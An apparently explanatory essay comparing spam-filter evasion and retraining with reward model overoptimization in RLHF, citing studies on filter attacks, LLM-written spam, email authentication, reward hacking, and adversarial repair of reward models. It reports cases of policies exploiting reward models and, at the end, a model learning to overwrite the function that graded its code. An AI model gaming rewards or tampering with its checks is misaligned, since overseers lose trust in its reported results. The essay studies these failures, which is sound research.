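| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was harder to beat than naive Bayes when attackers had no feedback, but feedback made it much easier to beat, because it gives very large weights to some words and the attacker only has to find them. Lowd and Meek retrained it to keep the weights smaller. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected that shrinking the weights further would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

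Most of the benefit came from the first few thousand test messages. Against the maximum entropy filter, 4,262 messages cut the number of words needed from 149 to 20, and nearly 65,000 more cut it only to 9. Whether a search is worthwhile depends on how much mail the filter covers. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but think that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter covers only 1,000 accounts.

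### What retraining restored

Lowd and Meek then measured how much accuracy the filters lost and tried to restore it by retraining them. They took each spam message and added words chosen at random from a list of 1,000 good words until the message got through. If 100 words weren't enough, they sent the original message. They did this to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, added the whole set to the filters' original 500,000 training examples, and gave the new examples extra weight. They tested the retrained filters on another 5,000 messages.

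| Filter and attack | Fall in spam blocked, before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, first good words | 62.52% | −0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, strongest words | 87.22% | −1.38% |
| Maximum entropy, first good words | 99.76% | −0.30% |
| Maximum entropy, strongest words | 99.94% | 0.15% |

A negative number means the filter blocked slightly more spam than before the attack. The strongest attack removed almost all of the maximum entropy filter's protection, and retraining restored nearly all of it. Retraining required new examples equal to only 1% of the original training data.

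But the attacker in this experiment didn't adapt to the retrained filter. The test messages contained words from the same lists as the retraining messages, so the filter only had to learn that those words were no longer signs of legitimate mail. A real spammer could repeat the search against the new filter. Lowd and Meek also chose the extra weight for the new examples by what worked best on the test mail, which makes retraining look slightly more effective than it would be in practice.

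They write that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words. At one test message a second, the shorter word searches would take about an hour and the longer ones 17 to 19 hours, though a spammer could finish sooner by running many tests at once. By 2007, Microsoft could also train a new Hotmail filter in about an hour, but only after users had labeled examples of the new attack. With the two sides this close, an operator's speed depends mostly on how soon users provide those labels, and a spammer's speed depends mostly on how many test messages he can send before the operator notices.

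Retraining can also make a filter worse if the new spam examples are more recent than the legitimate ones. Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained a filter on recent spam and older legitimate mail, as an operator might if spam traps supplied fresh spam but few users labeled their good mail. In one mailbox, the filter blocked a rapidly growing share of legitimate messages, even when the legitimate training mail was only a month or two older than the spam. It had learned to recognize new messages instead of spam, using clues such as mail server names and whether the time stamp was in daylight saving time. Once the researchers removed those clues, fresh spam improved the filter. In the other mailbox, updating with both kinds of mail still worked better than using either one alone.

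### Spam written by language models

Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could use a language model to turn a list of good words into plausible sentences. Spammers now have far better models than existed then and use them heavily.

The email security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago analyzed malicious and unwanted mail from February 2022 to April 2025 in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). They trained detectors to recognize AI-written text, using mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as examples of human writing. By April 2025, the detectors classed 51% of spam as AI-written, but only 14% of business email compromise attacks, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

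The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than those written by people, but were no more urgent. Spammers also seemed to be sending several versions of the same message to see which worked best. The attacks on the Hotmail filters relied on similar trial and error, and a language model can produce each new version with almost no effort. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told Shein (2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers mainly use AI to evade filters and reduce mistakes.

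Barracuda's study measures how often spammers use language models but not how well this works. Despite the report's title, it doesn't show that AI-written spam reaches inboxes, because the messages were ones that Barracuda's own systems had detected. The report itself says that most of the mail in an average junk folder is probably AI-written.

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested whether spam rewritten by a language model could get past SpamAssassin. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, rewrite spam in less aggressive language. They kept only messages that the filter had caught before the rewriting, and ran the test once with the original headers and once with most of them removed.

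| Headers | Spam missed before rewriting | Caught spam that passed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38% | 9.4% (107 of 1,135) |
| Mostly removed | 91% | 73.7% (101 of 137) |

The study's headline figure of 73.7% comes from a filter that could hardly detect spam. Without most of the headers, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam before anybody rewrote it. With the original headers, rewriting got only 9.4% through. Rewriting still worked far more often than replacing individual suspicious words with milder ones, which succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, and it cost just 0.17 cents per message. Josten and Weis used SpamAssassin's default settings and spam that was almost 20 years old. They didn't retrain the filter on the rewritten messages, so their study doesn't show how much accuracy retraining would have restored.

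Commercial mail services can also miss AI-written fraud. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) tested Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo with 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o, and Gmail and Outlook let more of them through than Yahoo. But 63 messages don't produce the complaints and sending patterns that a mail service would see in a large campaign. A classifier trained on features of writing style, such as the number of commands and the use of "I", identified AI-generated phishing with 96% accuracy. A spammer could ask a language model to change those features, and the abstract reports no test of that.

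Filters can also use language models. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a collection of 3,300 real emails and 19,800 AI-written variants. Both models detected phishing well without special training. They had more trouble distinguishing spam from legitimate mail, a boundary the paper calls subjective, so understanding the text better won't always be enough to tell them apart.

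The best current evidence on complete filters is the Virus Bulletin test from May 2026, in which nine of eleven products caught more than 99.3% of spam. Virus Bulletin didn't report how much of that spam was AI-written. If half of it was, and the nine products missed only AI-written messages, each still caught more than 98.6% of the AI-written spam. But most spam in the test was sent in bulk, so this estimate is weak evidence of how well the products catch a carefully written request for money sent to one person.

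## How fast reward models lose accuracy and what retraining restores

Unlike a spam filter's operator, who doesn't choose how hard spammers attack, a developer using RLHF decides how long to train a policy against a reward model. Developers therefore want to know how much they can train before a higher score stops meaning a better answer. Training past that point is called overoptimization. Researchers have measured when it starts and whether retraining the reward model postpones it.

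### The curves from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurement affordable by replacing human raters with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimized against a smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

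They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, while the policy itself doesn't change. The other method was reinforcement learning. Under both, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is

- for best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
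- for reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors cancel the improvement. Both have to come from data. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve is easy to work out. This example uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
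|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. Choosing among ten answers gives 83% of the largest possible gain, and choosing among 60,000 still gives two-thirds of it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the result for 60,000.

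Best-of-n sampling stays close to the starting model, so losing the whole gain would take 24 million answers here. Reinforcement learning can move much further from it, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. In these experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Log d grows more slowly than d, but training can continue long enough for quality to fall.

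Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score that training could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely beat guessing. A six-billion-parameter policy didn't overoptimize any sooner than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, which is mildly reassuring, though Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes. The KL penalty helped only as much as stopping training early would, but they thought this result might depend on their training settings.

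### What later work changed

Methods that skip the reward model, such as direct preference optimization, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

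The 2022 study left open how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an answer for a simplified model. The largest attainable gain grows in proportion to

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. If K is well above log M, the extra training risks overoptimization. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy. By this formula, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a million to support twice the KL divergence, and the attainable gain would rise by only about 41%.

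Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The formula fit well, although for the smallest reward model plain log M fit about as well. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, but random noise is a poor model of raters who all believe the same persuasive answer. They picked the best answers from a fixed model's output and haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or with policy training.

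### How soon the decline starts

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) looked for the turning point without a gold model. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Both had learned from the same kind of raters, so they could make the same mistakes, and the real decline may have started earlier.

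A more recent policy got worse within a training run of 200 steps, or 102,400 answers. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model with 35 billion parameters on two tasks that no program can check, replying to counseling patients and writing short stories. The counseling reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, the policy's score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 near the end, while its reward kept rising. On a creative writing benchmark, its score fell from 58.9 to 56.0.

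The policy had become repetitive. By the end, about 60% of its replies to patients began with "Okay", and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A rater has no reason to object to "Okay" in a single reply, so scoring replies separately can hardly detect this fault. Baldo and colleagues also had the policy write up to four replies in a row and included the earlier ones in the reward model's input, but quality still declined.

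These reward models lasted longer than the Hotmail filters, which failed after a few thousand test messages, but the two measures aren't equivalent. An attacker needed only one list of words that worked against the filters, while these researchers were looking for a fall in average quality.

### Retraining on new human labels

The obvious remedy when a policy starts writing answers unlike those the raters saw is to have raters judge the new answers. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week for about five weeks in the early days of RLHF assistants. Crowdworkers compared answers from the latest policies. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and used it to train a new policy. They used several policies at once because RLHF narrows the range of a model's answers, which would otherwise have narrowed the data too.

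To check whether freshness mattered and not just quantity, they trained policies on two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only the oldest data. The other was one-third old data, one-third comparisons of answers that an earlier reward model had selected, and one-third comparisons from the weekly refresh. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

Retraining didn't make the reward model as accurate on new answers as on old ones. The final model, trained on all the data, predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on the oldest data, 70% on the selected answers and 67% on the newest. Bai and colleagues think this is because good answers are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. Spam filters don't have this difficulty, because spam stays unwanted however skilled spammers become. Crowdworkers' ratings of the refreshed policies also didn't match the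 reward models' predictions.

Meta has kept up a slower retraining cycle for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, eight of them released in the nine months after the public launch in July 2024. For each version, Meta gathered recent conversations, had annotators compare possible replies, and retrained its reward models. It also discarded comparisons whose replies differed too much in length or number of emoji. Seven of the eight public versions increased users' engagement in week-long randomized tests.

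Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from ordinary users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Among people who used the characters at all, engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for 60%, based largely on this one failure.

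So even a fresh reward model can fail within a single cycle. Meta noticed because it tracked real users' behavior as well as the reward model's scores. Engagement is a questionable measure of quality, though, since a chatbot can hold people's attention without doing them any good.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses an existing open reward model throughout and no new human annotation. Its developers monitor the reward on a separate set of prompts every few steps. This can reveal overfitting to the training prompts, but it still depends on a reward model being accurate. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a middle course, which updates the reward model during training using its own scores of the policy's current answers. This adapts the reward model to the new answers but adds no new information about what people think of them.

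### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

The 2022 formula also predicts the effect of retraining. If a developer covers the distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gain should increase by β × d × log k. With β = 0.25 and d = 20, a second round adds 3.5 points, a third adds 2.0 and a fourth adds 1.4. This assumes that every new reward model is as good on the new answers as the first was on the old ones, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

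Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had only 410 million parameters, and a gold model with seven billion parameters labeled 1,000 new pairs of answers each round in place of humans. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, ending lower than it began. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores shrank with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained with every method they tried.

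Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best by a wide margin. This may resemble spam filtering, where old tricks returned after SpamAssassin's developers had dropped the rules against them. A policy that restarts from the original model in each round, as in the best version of this experiment, could also rediscover an old trick.

But most of the benefit probably came from having more labels. By the fourth round, the full collection held 4,000 comparisons, while a reward model trained only on the newest labels had 1,000. When Wolf and colleagues mixed old and new labels but kept the total at 1,000, the result was only slightly better than using the newest alone. In the 2022 study, reward models with fewer than 2,000 comparisons had learned almost nothing, so the models trained on 1,000 may have had too little data. Fresh labels did help even without a larger total,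 since the newest 1,000 gave much better results than the first 1,000.

Restarting the policy also mattered. When the researchers continued training a policy that had already overoptimized, better reward models didn't fix it. Developers who discover a trick late may therefore have to discard the training done after the policy learned it.

### The labeler that can't be wrong

In these simulations, the gold model's score is correct by definition. If a policy invents a statistic that raises the ratings from both the reward model and the labeler, the gold score rises and the experiment records an improvement.

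Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work. The simulations are good evidence that retraining brings a reward model closer to its labels. They can't show whether RLHF teaches models to mislead their raters, because the simulated rater can't be misled.

Real raters can be wrong in ways that the simulations leave out. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. They also often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, although their instructions said lying isn't helpful. Weekly retraining on these raters' labels could make a policy more popular and also better at inventing links. Testing this would require retraining on ordinary raters' labels for several rounds and then checking the answers against experts' judgments, which none of these retraining studies did.

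The survey by Wang and colleagues makes the stronger claim that when a policy and a judge keep adapting to each other, they often converge on shared blind spots. These could include false explanations that raters believe.

### Finding the flaws before the policy does

Developers can also search for a reward model's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Four people checked a sample of 50 attacks on each of three leading reward models, without knowing which method had produced each attack.

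| Reward model | Attacks that people confirmed | An answer that fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | Repeated the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | Had gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | Had no punctuation |

When the researchers trained an ordinary policy for three times as long as was useful, only 18% to 24% of its answers counted as successful attacks. So reward models have many more weaknesses than ordinary training finds. The Llama-Nemotron model was also the gold standard in Bukharin and colleagues' simulations, and Aouad and colleagues used a model from the same series. Training a policy against a different reward model doesn't reward it for exploiting flaws peculiar to the gold model, but it is still odd to define truth by a model that will accept gibberish.

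The repair required no human labels. The researchers added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer as the winner and an attack as the loser, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as before. In the simulation, however, their best score was only slightly higher, so the repair mainly delayed the decline. The procedure took three times the computing power of standard RLHF.

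A person would immediately notice any of the three flaws in the table. The method finds them because the two reward models score the flawed responses differently. If both models give a convincing falsehood a high score, the method misses it, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues point out.

Reward model ensembles have the same weakness. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so a policy has to score well on more than one. If one of four models gives eight extra points for a meaningless phrase, the average rises by two points, while the lowest score may not rise at all. But if all four learned from raters who favor a confident tone, that tone will raise both the average and the minimum.

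Bukharin and colleagues report that earlier studies found ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. They also found that disagreement between two reward models was almost uncorrelated with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05), but had a correlation of −0.70 with the quality of answers from the attacking policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, averaging the reward models from all the rounds was no better than using the latest one. Taking the lowest score worked much better with larger reward models, and by the fourth round it came close to the method that kept all the labels.

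### Repairs during training

A reward model can also acquire new weaknesses as fast as developers repair the old ones. Baldo and colleagues took the bad habits they had found in the counseling model and built about 15,000 pairs that ranked an answer with none of them above an answer with at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and retrained the reward model. The next policy exploited it too, mostly in new ways. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons had risen only from 78.48% to 78.61%, so that test did not show how well it would resist exploitation during training.

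The experiment covered a single round. The winning answers had to score in the top quarter according to the old reward model, so any habits that nobody had yet identified could pass into the new one. Fresh human labels would have avoided this problem.

The paper's own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties while the policy is training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for patterns that the reward seems to encourage, and may write one new penalty. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list and subtracts half a point for each match.

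| Training | Counseling, best score | Counseling, near the end | Stories, best score | Stories, near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The same language model wrote the penalties and scored the counseling benchmark, which could have favored the method, but the penalties also did better when a different model did the scoring. The penalties didn't stop the decline completely, and they work only after a habit has begun to spread. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose just as before until a penalty covered it. Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers triggers it, so an old habit could return, though the next review might catch it within a few steps. The reviewing model would never add a penalty for a habit it mistakes for good work.

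Some judges don't lose accuracy, at least over a short run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small policy answered questions for which the researchers had an answer key that the judge never saw. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Answers got longer, but the judge didn't give higher rewards for length. The run was a quarter as long as Baldo and colleagues' and used questions with definite right answers, which give a judge more to check than a counseling reply does. In 57% of the groups of eight answers compared during training, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so even an accurate reward left the policy almost nothing to learn from in those groups.

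## Whether evidence that is costly to fake works better than judging content

A policy can change almost everything about the text that a reward model scores. A spammer has less freedom, because a filter can also check where a message came from. In Josten and Weis's test, SpamAssassin missed far more spam without most of the headers, which record how a message was sent. Mail operators may therefore have contained spam more by checking things that senders couldn't easily forge than by reading messages. If so, developers might do better to reward evidence such as passing tests than to improve the judges that read answers.

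### Checking who sent a message

Email's original design lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. Mail servers now use three checks to catch forged addresses:

1. **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): The owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
2. **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): The sending server signs the message with a secret key. The receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the domain's owner has published.
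3. **DMARC**: The receiving server checks that a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail.

Under a "quarantine" policy, the receiving server should treat a failed message as suspicious, and under "reject" it should drop the message, according to APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024). Under "none", the server need not take any action.

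Forging a DKIM signature without the secret key is practically impossible. But a spammer can buy a new domain for less than a dollar and sign mail from it correctly, so authentication proves which domain sent a message, not whether the message is honest. It is more useful combined with reputation, a record of how a domain or server has behaved. A new domain has no record, and the only honest way to build a good one is to send mail that people want over a period of time.

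A blocklist is a simple kind of reputation system. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam, and compared its machines with a public blocklist. Of 40,864 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% were listed at some point. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and the rest were typically listed within about an hour and a half. Most mail domains accepted less spam from a machine after it was listed, although some domains may have learned to recognize the messages instead.

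The same study shows that refusing mail from known spammers and filtering mail after accepting it were both effective. Hotmail refused most of Storm's spam outright, while Gmail accepted much of it and then moved it to the junk folder. None of the pharmacy spam reached the researchers' test inboxes at Hotmail, and only 0.007% reached those at Gmail.

### What the 2024 rules changed

In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail. By October 2023, Gmail users were receiving 75% fewer unauthenticated messages, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). Google then announced stricter rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024, these bulk senders had to authenticate their mail properly, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep the share of their messages that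 users reported as spam below 0.3%.

Google later said that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If both figures describe the same change, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

These numbers measure authentication, not spam. If a newsletter or a spammer started signing its mail, the count of unauthenticated messages would fall, but people wouldn't receive any less spam. Google said Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware both before and after the rules, so that figure doesn't show an effect either.

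Many domain owners did only what the rules required. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* counted 2.32 million new adopters between February and December 2024, more than twice the rate of the year before. But Google accepted a policy of "none", and Berezin (2026) found that only 46.9% of about 458,000 domains with a DMARC record fully enforced a policy of quarantine or reject. Choosing "none" is much like the spammer's lowest-cost change in Dalvi and colleagues' game, except that most of these senders are honest.

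DMARC's effect may depend on enforcement. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* lists the United States among the countries with strict DMARC mandates. The share of phishing emails that mail systems accepted there fell from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2025, while countries where DMARC was voluntary, such as the Netherlands, saw little or no improvement. The figures come from a vendor, and these countries differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Since November 2025, Google has also been delaying or rejecting more mail that breaks its rules, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

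Judging content still helps to block spam. In *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024), Andy Wen of Google credited a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam with blocking 20% more spam. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. Google changed both how it judged content and how it used hard-to-fake evidence that year, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

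### Hijacked accounts and borrowed reputations

Spammers who can't fake a good reputation can often use someone else's. In Microsoft's *Today is my six year mark* (2010), a spam fighter named "reputation hijacking" as one of the two biggest changes in six years. Botnets had begun opening free webmail accounts and sending spam through those services' trusted servers. Spam sites similarly got into Google's results by taking over established domains.

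Mail sent from such an account passes every authentication check. Cloudflare reports that 89% of unwanted messages passed authentication and that attackers often send from providers such as Microsoft and Google. Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024) reports that the security company Darktrace found that 62% of 17.8 million phishing emails passed DMARC.

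Those percentages could occur even if authentication stops most attacks. Suppose 800 of 1,000 phishing messages have forged senders and 200 come from hijacked accounts. If mail servers reject 700 of the forged messages before a security company sees them, 200 of the remaining 300, or 67%, will have passed authentication. That share rises as mail servers reject more of the forged messages.

Reputation checks can also hurt honest newcomers. Berezin notes that it has become hard to set up a new mail server and get its messages accepted at scale. A content filter can approve a good message from a stranger, but a reputation system has no history by which to judge the sender.

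### How few messages led to a sale

Most spammers also need customers to pay them, which gives defenders something else to check. To find out how often spam leads to a sale, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of its messages. The new links led to a harmless copy of the spammers' pharmacy site, where the researchers counted a sale if a visitor reached the purchase page.

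| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

The pharmacy campaign drew one order for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. Hiring someone else to send the spam cost up to $80 per million, so the campaign would have lost money at that price. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves and therefore paid much less. The researchers estimated that the whole botnet could bring in about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam, before the store took its share.

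Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns. But if margins were this thin, a defender didn't have to block every message, because raising the spammers' costs a little might have been enough.

### Three banks

Three years later, in *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for which of spammers' costs would be easiest to raise. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, traced the sites that sold drugs, replica goods and software, and placed more than 100 orders. They found that most spammers worked on commission for a smaller number of stores, which handled payment and shipping.

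The researchers had bank details for 76 of the purchases, and only 13 banks had processed them. When stores are weighted by the amount of spam advertising them, three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods. This estimate assumes that every site belonging to a store used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the sites they bought from.

| What a store needs | Alternatives | Cost of a replacement |
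|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 registrars | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web server | Thousands of hosting companies, millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month |
| Card payments | A small number of willing banks | Days or weeks of delay, setup fees and often the loss of money the bank is holding |

A spam filter blocks messages, which are the easiest part of the operation for a spammer to replace. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain payments to the few banks that served the stores advertised by spam. With a handful of undercover purchases, defenders could update the list of those banks faster than a store could open a new account, which the researchers call a rare asymmetry in the defenders' favor.

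### What happened when payments stopped

Brand owners and card companies soon tried something similar, according to Savage (2013), one of the researchers. Brand owners bought counterfeit products and used the card transactions to identify the sellers' banks. They then complained to the card companies, which passed the complaints on to the banks. Each bank had to close the seller's account or risk a fine. Savage said this worked "amazingly well".

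*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked 40 of these selling operations for two years. When an operation's payment account went out of use, the researchers recorded the result of their next attempted purchase.

| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
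| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually got a seller's account closed within a month, but most sellers found another bank. The share of sellers that stopped taking payments altogether was hardly higher after a complaint. Changing banks was still expensive, because banks hold back part of a risky seller's revenue and may keep that money if there is trouble. McCoy and colleagues say these losses could exceed $1 million.

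Counterfeit software sellers suffered most. After a complaint, 38% never completed another sale to the researchers, compared with 18% of those whose accounts closed without a complaint. One software company had pursued every seller and every new account they opened. One participant wrote on a Russian forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era," OEM being the trade's name for counterfeit software. Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough and did less damage, though Krebs on Security (2012) describes pharmacy operators' own laments as some of the best evidence that the method worked.

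The sellers adapted here too. Some stopped offering products from brands that complained. Others began labeling drug sales as cosmetics or groceries in the card system, and the share of pharmacy payments with the wrong label rose from about 10% in 2010 to about 70% by the end of the study. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain, much as spammers send mail through hijacked accounts.

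Many of these disguises cost sales, unlike adding innocent words to an email. Some pharmacies started asking new customers for photo identification to catch undercover buyers. One of their advertisers complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

These studies measured payments, so they don't show how much the closures reduced spam volume. They also cover only spam that sells something by card. A fraudster who persuades an accountant to transfer money doesn't need a merchant account, so closing merchant accounts wouldn't stop that fraud. The evidence supports the limited claim that checks on senders and payments forced spammers into more expensive changes than content filters did, but nobody has measured which kept more spam out of inboxes.

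### Rewards from checkable results

The nearest equivalent in model training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on whether an answer works. A program runs the model's code against tests, or compares its answer to a math problem with the known solution, so no reward model has to judge how the answer reads. Wen and colleagues' programming model did better under a reward of this kind than under the two easy tests.

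Each kind of check makes a different shortcut expensive.

| Task | Check | What cheating would require | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problem | Compare with the known answer | Guessing or finding the answer | Faulty reasoning |
| Program | Run tests | Passing the tests without solving the problem, or interfering with them | Faults that no test covers |
| Formal proof | Software verifies each step | A flaw in the software | A theorem that doesn't say what people meant |
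| Forecast | Wait for the event | Influencing the event | Luck |
| Advice | Follow up months later | Influencing what the user reports | Other causes of the result |

Tests catch a fault only if they include an input that triggers it. Suppose a program gives wrong results for 5% of possible inputs and the tests are a random sample of all possible inputs. The program has a 90% chance of passing two tests, a 17% chance of passing 34 (the average in Wen and colleagues' full sets) and less than a 1% chance of passing 100. Adding tests therefore makes a faulty program much less likely to earn the reward, provided that the tests don't all miss the same fault.

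Formal proofs are the hardest kind of evidence to fake. Every step is written in a language that software can check, so unless the software has a flaw, the only way to get a proof accepted is to prove the theorem. The weak point is translating the original question into that language. If somebody leaves out a condition and the formal statement becomes trivial, a correct proof of it doesn't answer the original question.

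For many other tasks, the best evidence comes later. Banks often hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days because customers may dispute a charge long after buying. A developer could similarly wait to see whether a repair lasted or a user regretted some advice. An answer that only sounded right would be less likely to pass such a check than to get a good rating after three minutes.

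Later outcomes are difficult to use in training, however, because a run like Baldo and colleagues' produces far too many answers to follow up individually, and a developer who waits six months will probably have replaced the model. They are more practical for checking a sample of a finished model's work. They also have to measure something closer to real benefit than the engagement Meta tracked for its AI characters.

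Some tasks have no good check. No program can decide whether a reply to a counseling patient was wise or a short story was moving, and the "fuzzy" research judgments that Leike's team struggled with have no answer key. In other tasks, a program can check part of the work. For example, a program could easily have caught the broken web links that Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers liked, but checking whether a working link supports the claim beside it is harder. Developers still need a rater or a reward model for the rest, and the policy can still exploit that part of the reward.

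### How models game the checks

Wang and colleagues argue that checkable rewards are too narrow, although people often assume they are safe because a program assigns them. If only the final answer counts, a model gets the same reward for a lucky guess with invented reasoning as for a careful solution. A model that can run code or use other software may also tamper with the tests or records that determine its reward. Such tampering doesn't rely on surface features, since the answer doesn't have to look good to anyone.

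In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems. They deliberately left a flaw in the grading system that let the model's code replace the function that graded it. The instructions named the function but didn't say it could be replaced. Before training, the model cheated or tried to on 0.09% of problems. In every training run, it learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 steps.

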